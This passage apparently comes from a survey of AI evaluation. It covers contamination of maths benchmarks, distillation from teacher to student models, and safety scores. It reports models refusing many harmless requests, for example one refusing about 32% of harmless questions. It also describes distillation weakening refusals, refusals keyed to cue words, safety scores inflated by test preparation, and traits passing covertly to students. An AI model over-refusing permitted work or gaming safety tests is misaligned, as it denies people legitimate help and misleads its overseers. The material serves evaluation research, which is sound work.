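Altering old questions takes much less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. All 25 models tested tended to do worse on the new versions. The researchers took this as a sign of weak logical reasoning and possibly of contamination. Factory-GSM similarly moves GSM8K problems to a new setting.

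In an invented problem, a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50, leaving 22. The example helps show what each kind of change to the question can detect.

| Change | Right answer | Would a memorised "22" still be right? | Harder for an honest model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker becomes a florist and the rolls become roses | 22 | Yes | Hardly |
| 7 trays of 11 rolls, 48 sold | 29 | No | Hardly |
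| 638 trays of 127 rolls, 54,918 sold | 26,108 | No | Yes |
| "Five of the rolls are smaller than average" | 22 | Yes | Somewhat |

Changing the numbers in a question cleanly separates memorization from difficulty only if the new numbers are about the same size as the old ones. A model that has memorized the answer will then fail, while one that can do the calculation should find the new version as easy as the original. If the new numbers are much larger, both models may fail. For a multiplication question with two-digit numbers, an evaluator can check for this by making two sets of variants, one with numbers up to 99 and one with numbers up to 9,999. A drop in accuracy on both sets suggests that the model depended on the original question, whereas a drop on the second set alone may just mean that it multiplies large numbers poorly.

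Wrong answers are also informative, though an overall score counts them all the same. If the right answer to an altered question is 29 and a model answers "22", it has probably recalled the answer to the original question. If it answers "39", it more likely made a subtraction error.

The drops in *GSM-Symbolic* are also less certain than they look. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) use the study as an example of why language model research needs better statistics. A model that solves 80% of 100 questions has a standard error of up to 4 points. Writing 50 versions of each template makes the score on the altered questions more precise, but the original score is still based on 100 answers. The drop for a single model is often not statistically significant.

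The drop across so many models is better evidence that the effect is real, but it doesn't show the cause. All the models answered versions of the same 100 questions, so if the new numbers made the arithmetic a little harder, every model would tend to lose points. As with GSM1k, checking for this would require a reference model known not to have seen the original questions.

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops. One question was how many kiwis someone had, with the added detail that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. This mistake can't come from a memorised answer, because the clause doesn't change the answer and a model that recalled it would be right. It could come from a habit of using every number, learned on exercises where every number usually has a use. A synthetic corpus full of such exercises would teach that habit well.

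A model may also have a sensible reason to use the clause. If the baker problem mentioned that five rolls were burnt, many people would assume the baker threw them away. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with leading models of 2026. The effect became drastically smaller once its author removed the questions in which the added clause might matter. The author concludes that most of the drop came from models reasonably interpreting ambiguous information. The result depends on who decides which clauses matter, and ideally that person wouldn't know which questions the models had failed. Still, the result is a good reason not to cite the 2024 drops as a description of current models.

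### Estimating ability from the demands of each question

An average score is little help in predicting how a model will do on a particular question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't account for how hard the next problem is, and it is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics tests. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to replace the average with a profile of the model's abilities.

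Eighteen written scales describe what a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical and quantitative reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. For example, a question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

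The model being tested then answers these questions, and the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. Each curve gives the model's ability score on that scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2.

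The researchers also trained a simple program to predict from a question's demands whether a model would answer it correctly. It did better than predictors based on embeddings or on a fine-tuned language model, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. Such predictions are closer to what a buyer or a safety evaluator needs than another average score, since both want to know how a model will do on work that nobody has tested it on.

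Across 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Several kinds of reasoning were stronger in models that reason at length before answering, including the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after equal preparation, and it fits phi-4's strong reasoning and weak recall of facts. But the distilled models learned from a stronger teacher and also reason at length, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

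The scale for unusual questions is meant to keep familiarity from being mistaken for reasoning ability. If a model does well only on common questions, its profile can show that. Synthetic data makes this correction less reliable because the scale rates how unusual a question appears to be, not how often a particular model has practised it. A developer could generate a million examples of a puzzle that hardly exists on the web and train a student model on them. The puzzle would still be rated as highly unusual, so the student's success would look like an ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

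An evaluator could check for teaching to the test by estimating a model's abilities from one set of tasks, predicting its score on new kinds of task with known demands, and comparing the prediction with the result. If the model fell well short of its predicted score but others with similar estimated abilities didn't, the estimate was probably too high. The evaluator would still have to choose new tasks that the developer hadn't also covered with synthetic exercises.

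## What a distilled model takes from its teacher

With a distilled model, unlike most models, an evaluator can give the same questions to the student, its teacher and the base model, which is the student before distillation. If distillation passed on general ability, the student's scores should have moved towards the teacher's on many kinds of test. If it mainly prepared the student for certain tests, the student's scores should have risen on those and stayed near the base model's on other tests.

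### Probabilities, answers and reasoning

In the most informative form of distillation, the student trains on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A teacher that has written "6 trays of 12 rolls make" might give 72 a probability of 0.9 and 62 a probability of 0.05, so the student learns the right answer and also which mistake is tempting. Training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities, often measured as:

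$$\sum_v T(v) \log \frac{T(v)}{S(v)}$$

Here *T*(*v*) and *S*(*v*) are the probabilities the teacher and student give to token *v*. The sum is zero when *T*(*v*) = *S*(*v*) for every token.

A teacher's probabilities can carry information that is not explicit in the training data. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teacher networks memorised the labels of a fixed set of items. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for only some items still learned something about the labels of the rest.

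Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's full probabilities, so they train on its text. If the text contains only answers, the student learns their content, layout and tone, but has to work out for itself how to get from question to answer. Written reasoning adds the steps in between. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured the difference for a model that uses websites. The student completed 41.5% of benchmark tasks after training on full records of the teacher's work, and 33.6% when the records left out the reasoning. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 250 characters lowered the score further, to 26.8%, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought.

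Developers also combine these forms. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that its 3-billion-parameter model rambled and repeated itself after ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning, and that training on a teacher's probabilities reduced the problem. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

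### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by training their own copies, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their broad dataset contained up to 150 million tokens of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

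The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. But the copies' accuracy on benchmarks of knowledge and programming stayed flat or fell. In one published example, a copy explains a machine learning method with the same confident opening and tidy list as ChatGPT but gets the method completely wrong, which a crowd worker without the relevant training could easily miss.

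Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table gives scores on Natural Questions.

| Base model | Before | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one narrow behaviour is far more feasible than copying a model's abilities in general. However, the targeted training questions were generated from ten examples in the benchmark's own validation set, so they resemble the test questions. Six thousand trivia answers can't cover much of Wikipedia, so part of the gain probably came from practice in giving short answers. The copies may have learned few facts even for the one test on which they improved.

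The study recommended building better base models, because fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Developers have since done that and also changed the imitation data. Recent student models train on billions of tokens of worked reasoning, often about problems whose answers a program can check. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to how much a current student can learn, though its warning about judging models by style still applies.

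### Calculating what the student keeps

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a student built on phi-4, which Microsoft had already trained largely on exercises. The team chose 1.4 million prompts, mostly in science, mathematics and programming, that were difficult but not impossible for phi-4. The teacher, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote reasoning and answers for them. The resulting dataset had 8.3 billion tokens, more than 50 times as many as the largest dataset in the ChatGPT study.

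Suppose *B*, *S* and *T* are the scores of the base model, the student and the teacher. The share of the teacher's advantage that the student keeps is:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S - B}{T - B}$$

On IFEval, the test of obeying instructions on which phi-4 had done badly, the base model scored 62.3, the student 83.4 and the teacher 91.5. The student gained 21.1 of a possible 29.2 points, or 72%. The same calculation for other tests gives these results:

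| Test | Base | Student | Teacher | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlenQA (simple logic in long texts) | 82.0 | 97.7 | 96.8 | 106% |
| Kitab (lists of books), sources supplied | 88.5 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 96% |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 83.5 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.3 | 83.4 | 91.5 | 72% |
| PhiBench (private, mixed tasks) | 58.2 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 63% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 71.5 | 74.3 | 79.4 | 35% |
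| Kitab, from memory | 19.3 | 23.2 | 37.9 | 21% |

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which uses the same formula, warns that the share becomes unstable when the teacher and the base model have similar scores. On Kitab with sources, the two scores are 5.5 points apart, so a one-point error in the student's score would change the share by 18 percentage points. The shares for FlenQA, IFEval and PhiBench are more stable because the gap between teacher and base model was larger.

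Kitab is informative because it asks for the same kind of answer, such as all the books an author published in a given decade, both with reference text in the prompt and from memory. The scores in the table are for precision, the proportion of listed books that meet the request. The student kept nearly all of the teacher's advantage when it had the reference text, but about a fifth when it worked from memory. This fits the 2023 finding that fine-tuning adds few facts, and it may also explain the low share on MMLU-Pro, which requires academic knowledge.

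Familiarity with the tests explains the table less well. FlenQA and IFEval were outside the subjects the training data was meant to cover, yet the student kept more of its teacher's performance on them than on MMLU-Pro, a standard academic benchmark. If the training had mainly prepared the model for well-known tests, we would expect the reverse. But the training mixture included logic puzzles, which may have helped on FlenQA.

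### Contests held after training

The team fixed phi-4-reasoning's training data before the 2025 AIME mathematics competition took place. The model averaged 63.1% on that competition, and its teacher averaged 82.5%. Abdin and colleagues report a gain of more than 50 points over the base model, so the base model must have scored below about 13%. The student therefore closed between 72% and 76% of the gap between the base model and the teacher. Because the competition came after the training data was fixed, leaked questions can't account for most of the student's progress in contest mathematics.

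Comparing scores with those from the previous year's contest, which was public during training, can reveal some inflation. The same report gives scores for another student, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6 | 63.1 | 11.5 |
| Its teacher, o3-mini | 88.0 | 82.5 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 69.3 | 51.5 | 17.8 |
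| Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 8.3 |

Both students lost about twice as many points as their teachers, partly because the teachers scored nearer the top of the scale. If the logistic model holds here, the teachers' drops imply 2025 scores of about 65% for phi-4-reasoning and 59% for the DeepSeek student. The students scored 2 and 8 points lower than that, respectively. Each contest has only 30 questions, so the standard error of such a comparison is up to about 12 points. The phi-4-reasoning team also used AIME 2024 to choose its data and training settings, so some inflation on that contest is likely, but these numbers are too noisy to show it.

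As with phi-4's score on the American Mathematics Competitions, part of the gain may come from practice at contest problems. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) show how far such practice can go. They replaced all the parameters of Qwen models with random values, then trained them only on collections of problems with written reasoning, without any training on ordinary books or web pages. A 7-billion-parameter version still averaged 27.1% on four mathematics contests from 2024 and 2025, compared with 47.9% for the same design with normal pretraining. On competitive programming, a 14-billion-parameter version scored 51.0% and its pretrained counterpart 60.3%.

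Hassid and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning mainly fits models to the kinds of problem in the tests. Even with normal pretraining, models trained on mathematics did poorly at programming, and models trained on programming did poorly at mathematics. The makers of both datasets had screened them for test questions, so the low scores of models that started from random parameters aren't evidence of memorised answers. A model that solves a quarter of new contest problems has learned some mathematics, but the result shows that it needs little else to score well.

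### Transfer to other subjects

Phi-4-reasoning seems to contradict this, because it improved on tasks that its training didn't target. Phi-4-reasoning and a version trained further with reinforcement learning scored 30 to 60 points higher than phi-4 on scheduling meetings, planning routes and solving logical constraints. One difference is that Hassid and colleagues trained each model on a single subject, and they acknowledge that developers normally mix several.

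*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) tested the effect of mixing more directly. An 8-billion-parameter student learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher using only GSM8K problems. The student then did worse than its base model on other tasks, even though the teacher did better than that base model on them. When the researchers added 10% of broader mathematical data, the student beat the base model on all five benchmarks. A strong teacher is evidently not enough if the training problems are too narrow. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) similarly found that difficult questions needing varied strategies were the most efficient for transferring reasoning.

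Training problems don't always have to come from the subject being tested. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), on-policy distillation on programming or science questions generally improved students' mathematics, including on problems in Chinese and long problems made by joining shorter ones. The students were already distilled reasoning models, though, so the training may have strengthened mathematical skills they had learned before. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a student trained only on mathematics nearly tripled its score on a test of scientific research questions, from 1.7 to 5.0, but the score remained very low.

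Results for agents are less encouraging. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a teacher completed 20 of 44 tasks unlike those in the student's training, and the student completed 9 in one run and 11 in another. The student's average success rate was half the teacher's, but if the base model could already do some of the tasks, training closed less than half of the gap between the base model and the teacher.

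### Exposure that comes through the teacher

A teacher may have trained on a benchmark's questions before it writes anything for a student. Suppose one of those questions depends on an obscure chemical reaction. The student's developer can remove the question from the student's data, but the teacher may mention the same reaction when it solves a different chemistry problem, and a filter that compares questions won't detect this. The teacher's probabilities could pass on traces of the question even if its text doesn't.

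In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) tested an extreme case by training teachers on the test questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and then training students on medical exam questions using the teachers' probabilities. One student, a two-layer version of the small 2018 language model BERT, scored 73.9% on GPQA. The same network trained on medical questions without a teacher scored 25.8%, about chance level. A network that small can't do graduate-level science, so practically the whole gain was inflation. The effect was much weaker in a more modern student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 39.4% although its teacher scored 100%.

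The follow-up is closer to ordinary practice because some students saw only the teacher's text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, asked the exposed teachers 3,000 general questions unrelated to the benchmark. All four students that trained on the answers improved on GPQA, by an average of 4.8 points. As a control, one of these students was also trained with an unexposed teacher. It scored 31.3% with the exposed teacher and 26.3% with the unexposed one. The difference is 10 questions out of 198, or about one and a half standard errors, and most of the results come from a single training run.

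The same control on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, gave a difference of 8 points, too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. But those teachers had trained on ARC's official training questions, not on its test. The student therefore inherited preparation for a type of test, without any leaked answers. Searching the student's data, or even the teacher's, for test questions could not reveal this.

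Neither experiment covers the usual case, in which an exposed teacher writes long solutions to problems from the benchmark's own subject. An experimenter could train one copy of a teacher on the test questions and leave another copy clean, have both solve the same filtered problems, and train a student on each set of solutions. The difference between the students' scores would measure how much a student gains from its teacher's exposure.

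For comparison, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of leaving test questions in the training data. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a stronger model's solutions to clean problems raised its average on six benchmarks by about 11 points. Adding solutions to half of the test questions raised it by another 9. Exposure inherited from the teacher would normally have a weaker effect, so it seems unlikely to explain gains as large as phi-4-reasoning's 50 points on AIME 2025, a contest that the teacher's training also probably didn't include.

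### Judges related to the teacher

Many tests of open-ended writing use another language model as the judge. If the judge is the student's teacher, or a closely related model, it may favour the student because its writing seems familiar. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students against one another.

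The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. For students built on a Mistral model, the score averaged 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students built on a Qwen model showed the same pattern.

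Leakage appeared only when Gemini was one of the two models, so it depends on the pair. The score also shows that judges disagree but can't establish which of them is right. Two judges with different but reasonable style preferences would each tend to favor a student with their own style. Even so, a developer who uses the teacher as the judge gets a higher score than an unrelated judge would give, and readers can't tell how much higher.

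The effect for GPT-4o and Gemini fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Li and colleagues found that leakage increased with the share of the student's data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or layout cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini by nearly half, from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it knows the author wouldn't solve the problem. Questions with one definite answer, such as mathematical ones, showed the least leakage, so the AIME results above are safer than any score for helpfulness or writing. Developers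 who need a judge can use an unrelated one or adjust the judge's scores against human ratings. In a separate test, one such adjustment cut a measure of the judge's bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

### Students that surpass their teachers

The best argument that distillation passes on real ability is that some students end up better than their teachers. A student can't beat its teacher by copying it perfectly, but it can by combining the teacher's methods with its own earlier knowledge, or by learning only from the teacher's better work. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a student significantly outperformed its teacher only when the researchers filtered out explanations that gave away the known diagnosis.

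Other examples of students outscoring their teachers are less certain. Phi-4-reasoning scored 76.6% on OmniMath, a public collection of over 4,000 olympiad problems, while its teacher, o3-mini, scored 74.6%. The teacher's score varied by about 5 points between runs, so the 2-point lead could be luck. On the newer AIME 2025, the student was 19 points behind. The GSM8K student with the broader data scored 100% to its teacher's 95% on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, a lead of only two problems. The physics result in *SimpleOPD* is harder to dismiss, because a student trained on mathematics and no physics beat its mathematics teacher on physics olympiad problems. But the student may have been better at physics before the training, so the base model's score matters there too.

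*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) adds that equal scores don't show equal ability. A student might match its teacher's average while failing on different questions or guessing where the teacher would express uncertainty. A student's gains can also be narrow. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, the student kept 79% of its teacher's advantage on unseen murder mysteries but barely improved on a related set, which may have been too hard to show progress.

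To separate ability from preparation, we need tests where the two would lead to different results. One could first train the base model on the test's format, using problems and short answers but none of the teacher's reasoning. If the student's lead then disappeared, most of it came from preparation. Wang and Heckel found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after equal preparation, which favours real ability in that case. A further test would compare the student, its base model and its teacher on new problems in an unfamiliar format, with the necessary facts supplied. The student should keep about as much of the teacher's advantage there as on the familiar benchmark if it had learned to reason, but score little better than its base model if it had only practised for the benchmark.

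## Safety-behaviour scores of distilled models

A safety-behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or repeats popular falsehoods. A student model can learn these tendencies from its teacher, and its developer can also prepare it for the tests. An inflated safety score makes the model look safer than it is, possibly to the people deciding whether to release it, whereas an inflated mathematics score leads people to overestimate its ability.

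### How a student learns to refuse

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes one common method. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests and gives each to a teacher together with a written policy for that kind of request. The teacher reasons about the policy and then either refuses or helps. The developer removes the policy, uses another model to filter out poor replies, and fine-tunes the student on what is left, so the student must learn the policy from examples of its use. Simpler methods use only the teacher's refusals. Corrections instead pair a bad reply with a better one, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the bad one.

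A student can reproduce these replies by judging whether a request would cause harm, or by recognising what refused requests usually look like. If every training request containing the word "kill" got a refusal, a student could learn to refuse based on that word alone and still do well on a test full of threats. But it would also refuse to explain how to kill (stop) a Python process, and it might help with a politely worded harmful request. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that refusals on two public safety datasets depend largely on such cue words.

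Refusing can also be a habit of phrasing. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers started a pretrained model's replies with an apology, and the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike. A possible remedy, described in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), is to train on the reasons for refusing and leave out the refusal itself. Models trained this way refused fewer harmless requests, with no systematic loss of safety.

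### A second version of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a public set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match part of it and used them to measure how much exposure to the public questions had raised models' scores. They call the new set a retro-holdout because it is a held-out test written after the benchmark's release.

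TruthfulQA includes some questions because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues couldn't repeat this selection and used only the Misconceptions questions that hadn't gone through it. They wrote each new question without a language model, imitating the topic and sentence structure of a randomly drawn original. They then revised the set until it passed four checks.

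| Check | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Three models with training data older than TruthfulQA answer both sets | Scores 1 to 3 points apart | No difference |
| A small language model learns to tell the sets apart | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Similarity of embeddings within each set | No significant difference (*p* = 0.07) | No difference |

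Passing these checks doesn't prove the sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the margin of error was 7 or 8 points, so a moderately harder set could have passed. The checks are still stricter than most. When Haimes and colleagues applied them to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time, a classifier distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance.

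Tests of 20 models found scores inflated by up to 16 points. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The leading commercial models had shown almost no gap on GSM1k. One likely reason for the difference is that a strong model can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem, but needs to have learned the facts to tell which popular belief is false.

Like GSM1k, the new set can't detect score inflation from practice with this type of question, so total inflation could be larger than the study found. Part of the new set has been online since January 2024, so the set is a reliable check only on models whose training data ends before then.

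### Fresh safety prompts for recent models

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compares newer models' safety scores on fresh and public tests. A language model wrote the harmful prompts for the fresh tests, basing them on documented incidents involving AI. The public score is an average over nine safety tests. The table gives safety scores in per cent.

| Model | Public tests | Fresh prompts |
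|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 68.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.9 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.1 |

The drops do not measure inflation, because the two tests were never meant to be equally hard. Deniz and colleagues chose fresh prompts that were difficult and on which models disagreed. Under the gap formula, phi-4's inflation is 13.6 points with GPT-5 as the reference model and −17 points with GPT-4o.

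The public average also combines seven tests of whether a model refuses with two that check its output for harmful language. The average ranked models in an order unrelated to their order on the fresh prompts (Kendall's τ of −0.02). With only the seven refusal tests, agreement rose to 0.67, so much of the apparent failure of public tests came from averaging the two kinds together. But public scores near 100% still hide differences. Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters were 1.1 points apart on the public tests and 8.3 points apart on the fresh ones, and the smaller model was safer.

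Phi-4 scored 19 points higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on the fresh harmful prompts, probably in part because it is more ready to refuse in general. It also answered fewer harmless questions that sounded risky, 89.2% compared with 96.1% for GPT-4o. On factual questions, phi-4 ranked twelfth of fourteen models on both the public test and the fresh one, so there was little sign that it had been taught to the public test.

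### Students before and after distillation

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small models safer by training them on refusals. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The researchers then tested the students on a different benchmark, also in ten languages, only four of which were in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, and the table gives the students' rates.

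| Student | Before | After all the teacher's replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise for Llama could be chance, but the other two rises recurred when the researchers repeated the training. The students apparently learned to imitate the teacher, because they got better at predicting held-out refusals until about the second pass through the data. A developer who checked only those predictions would have concluded that the distillation was working.

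Zhang and colleagues blame replies that discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. These made up about a third of the teacher's output. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, so safety did carry over to a different test. The smaller dataset may also have disturbed the students less, so the type of reply may not explain the whole improvement. Training on the full set of replies also lowered all three students' GSM8K scores by 5 to 8 points.

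Training on harmless tasks can weaken refusals as well. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models on ordinary instructions. They presented the text either in the model's usual chat format, with special markers around each turn, or as plain text. They then tested every model in chat format. These are the rates of unsafe answers for a Gemma 2 student with 2 billion parameters:

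| Safety benchmark | Before | Distilled as plain text | Distilled in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |

The student now gave unsafe answers to half the prompts on SORRY-Bench, although its AdvBench results showed little change. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. Their control makes this doubtful, because the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench was only 18.3% when the student used chat format and the teacher didn't. The large rise appeared only when both used it. Whatever the cause, the damage depended heavily on a formatting choice unrelated to harm.

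A safer teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six students with reasoning from seven teachers, and the students' safety didn't follow the teachers' size or the teachers' safety on the training prompts. A student's token probabilities tended to be closer to its base model's when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. This suggests that the base model's behaviour persisted despite the new reasoning.

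In early 2025, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 less safe than the original model in every safety test. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), six distilled models averaged 74.0% at identifying risky content, compared with 76.2% for their base models. The average for all seven R1 models was 73.6%, which implies about 71% for the teacher if these are simple averages. On that estimate, the students' average had moved slightly towards the teacher's lower score. Further safety training raised the students' score to 83.1%, so the loss was easy to reverse, at least on this test.

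### The cost in needless refusals

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. In the comparison by Deniz and colleagues, Claude 3.5 had one of the best safety scores, 99.3% on both the public and the fresh prompts, but it also refused about 32% of the fresh harmless questions. A safety score therefore needs to be read alongside the rate of needless refusals.

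A student model may or may not inherit its teacher's tendency to refuse harmless requests. In one set-up in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the student only 10%, so a perfect copy of the teacher would have been less useful. With a different prompt template, the same teacher refused 12% and the same student 19.5%. Because changing the template reversed the ranking without any retraining, a small difference in refusal rates is weak evidence that two models really differ.

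*SafeSteer* (2026) reports the best result. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students, built on four different models, became safer without adopting this over-refusal. The method corrects the student's own answers and confines the correction to part of the training signal, so the student imitates the teacher much less than in ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's replies.

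### When ability passes for safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They combined scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark across chat models. A positive correlation means more capable models tended to look safer.

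| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

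The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the twelve ordinary benchmarks, so a typical one would correlate with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. TruthfulQA's correlation is close to that, so its ranking of models reflects capability nearly as much as the ordinary benchmarks' rankings do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem, and they use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

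Mistaking capability for truthfulness is a separate problem from score inflation. A student distilled on science problems may learn more facts and so repeat fewer misconceptions. Its higher TruthfulQA score would be real, but it wouldn't show that the student tells the truth when a falsehood would please the user. A retro-holdout can't detect this mistake, because the student would do better on the new questions too. It is more useful to compare the student with other models of equal capability. If the student gained 8 points and equally capable models typically score 8 points above its base model, distillation has added nothing specific to truthfulness.

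A model with fewer false beliefs is arguably safer in that respect, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties improve with capability, but argue that these properties would improve anyway, while the risk of misuse grows. The correlations come from models of 2024 or earlier and describe differences between models, so we can't infer from them what distillation does to any particular student.

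A model can also score as safe because it is unable to answer properly. Before distillation, Qwen3 8B gave irrelevant or garbled answers to 87% of the Swahili prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test, and none of those answers counted as unsafe. After distillation, that share fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. The student had become more fluent, and some of its earlier safety had come from failing to understand the prompts.

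### Traits that the training data doesn't mention

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which researchers filter out any visible reference to the trait before fine-tuning the student.

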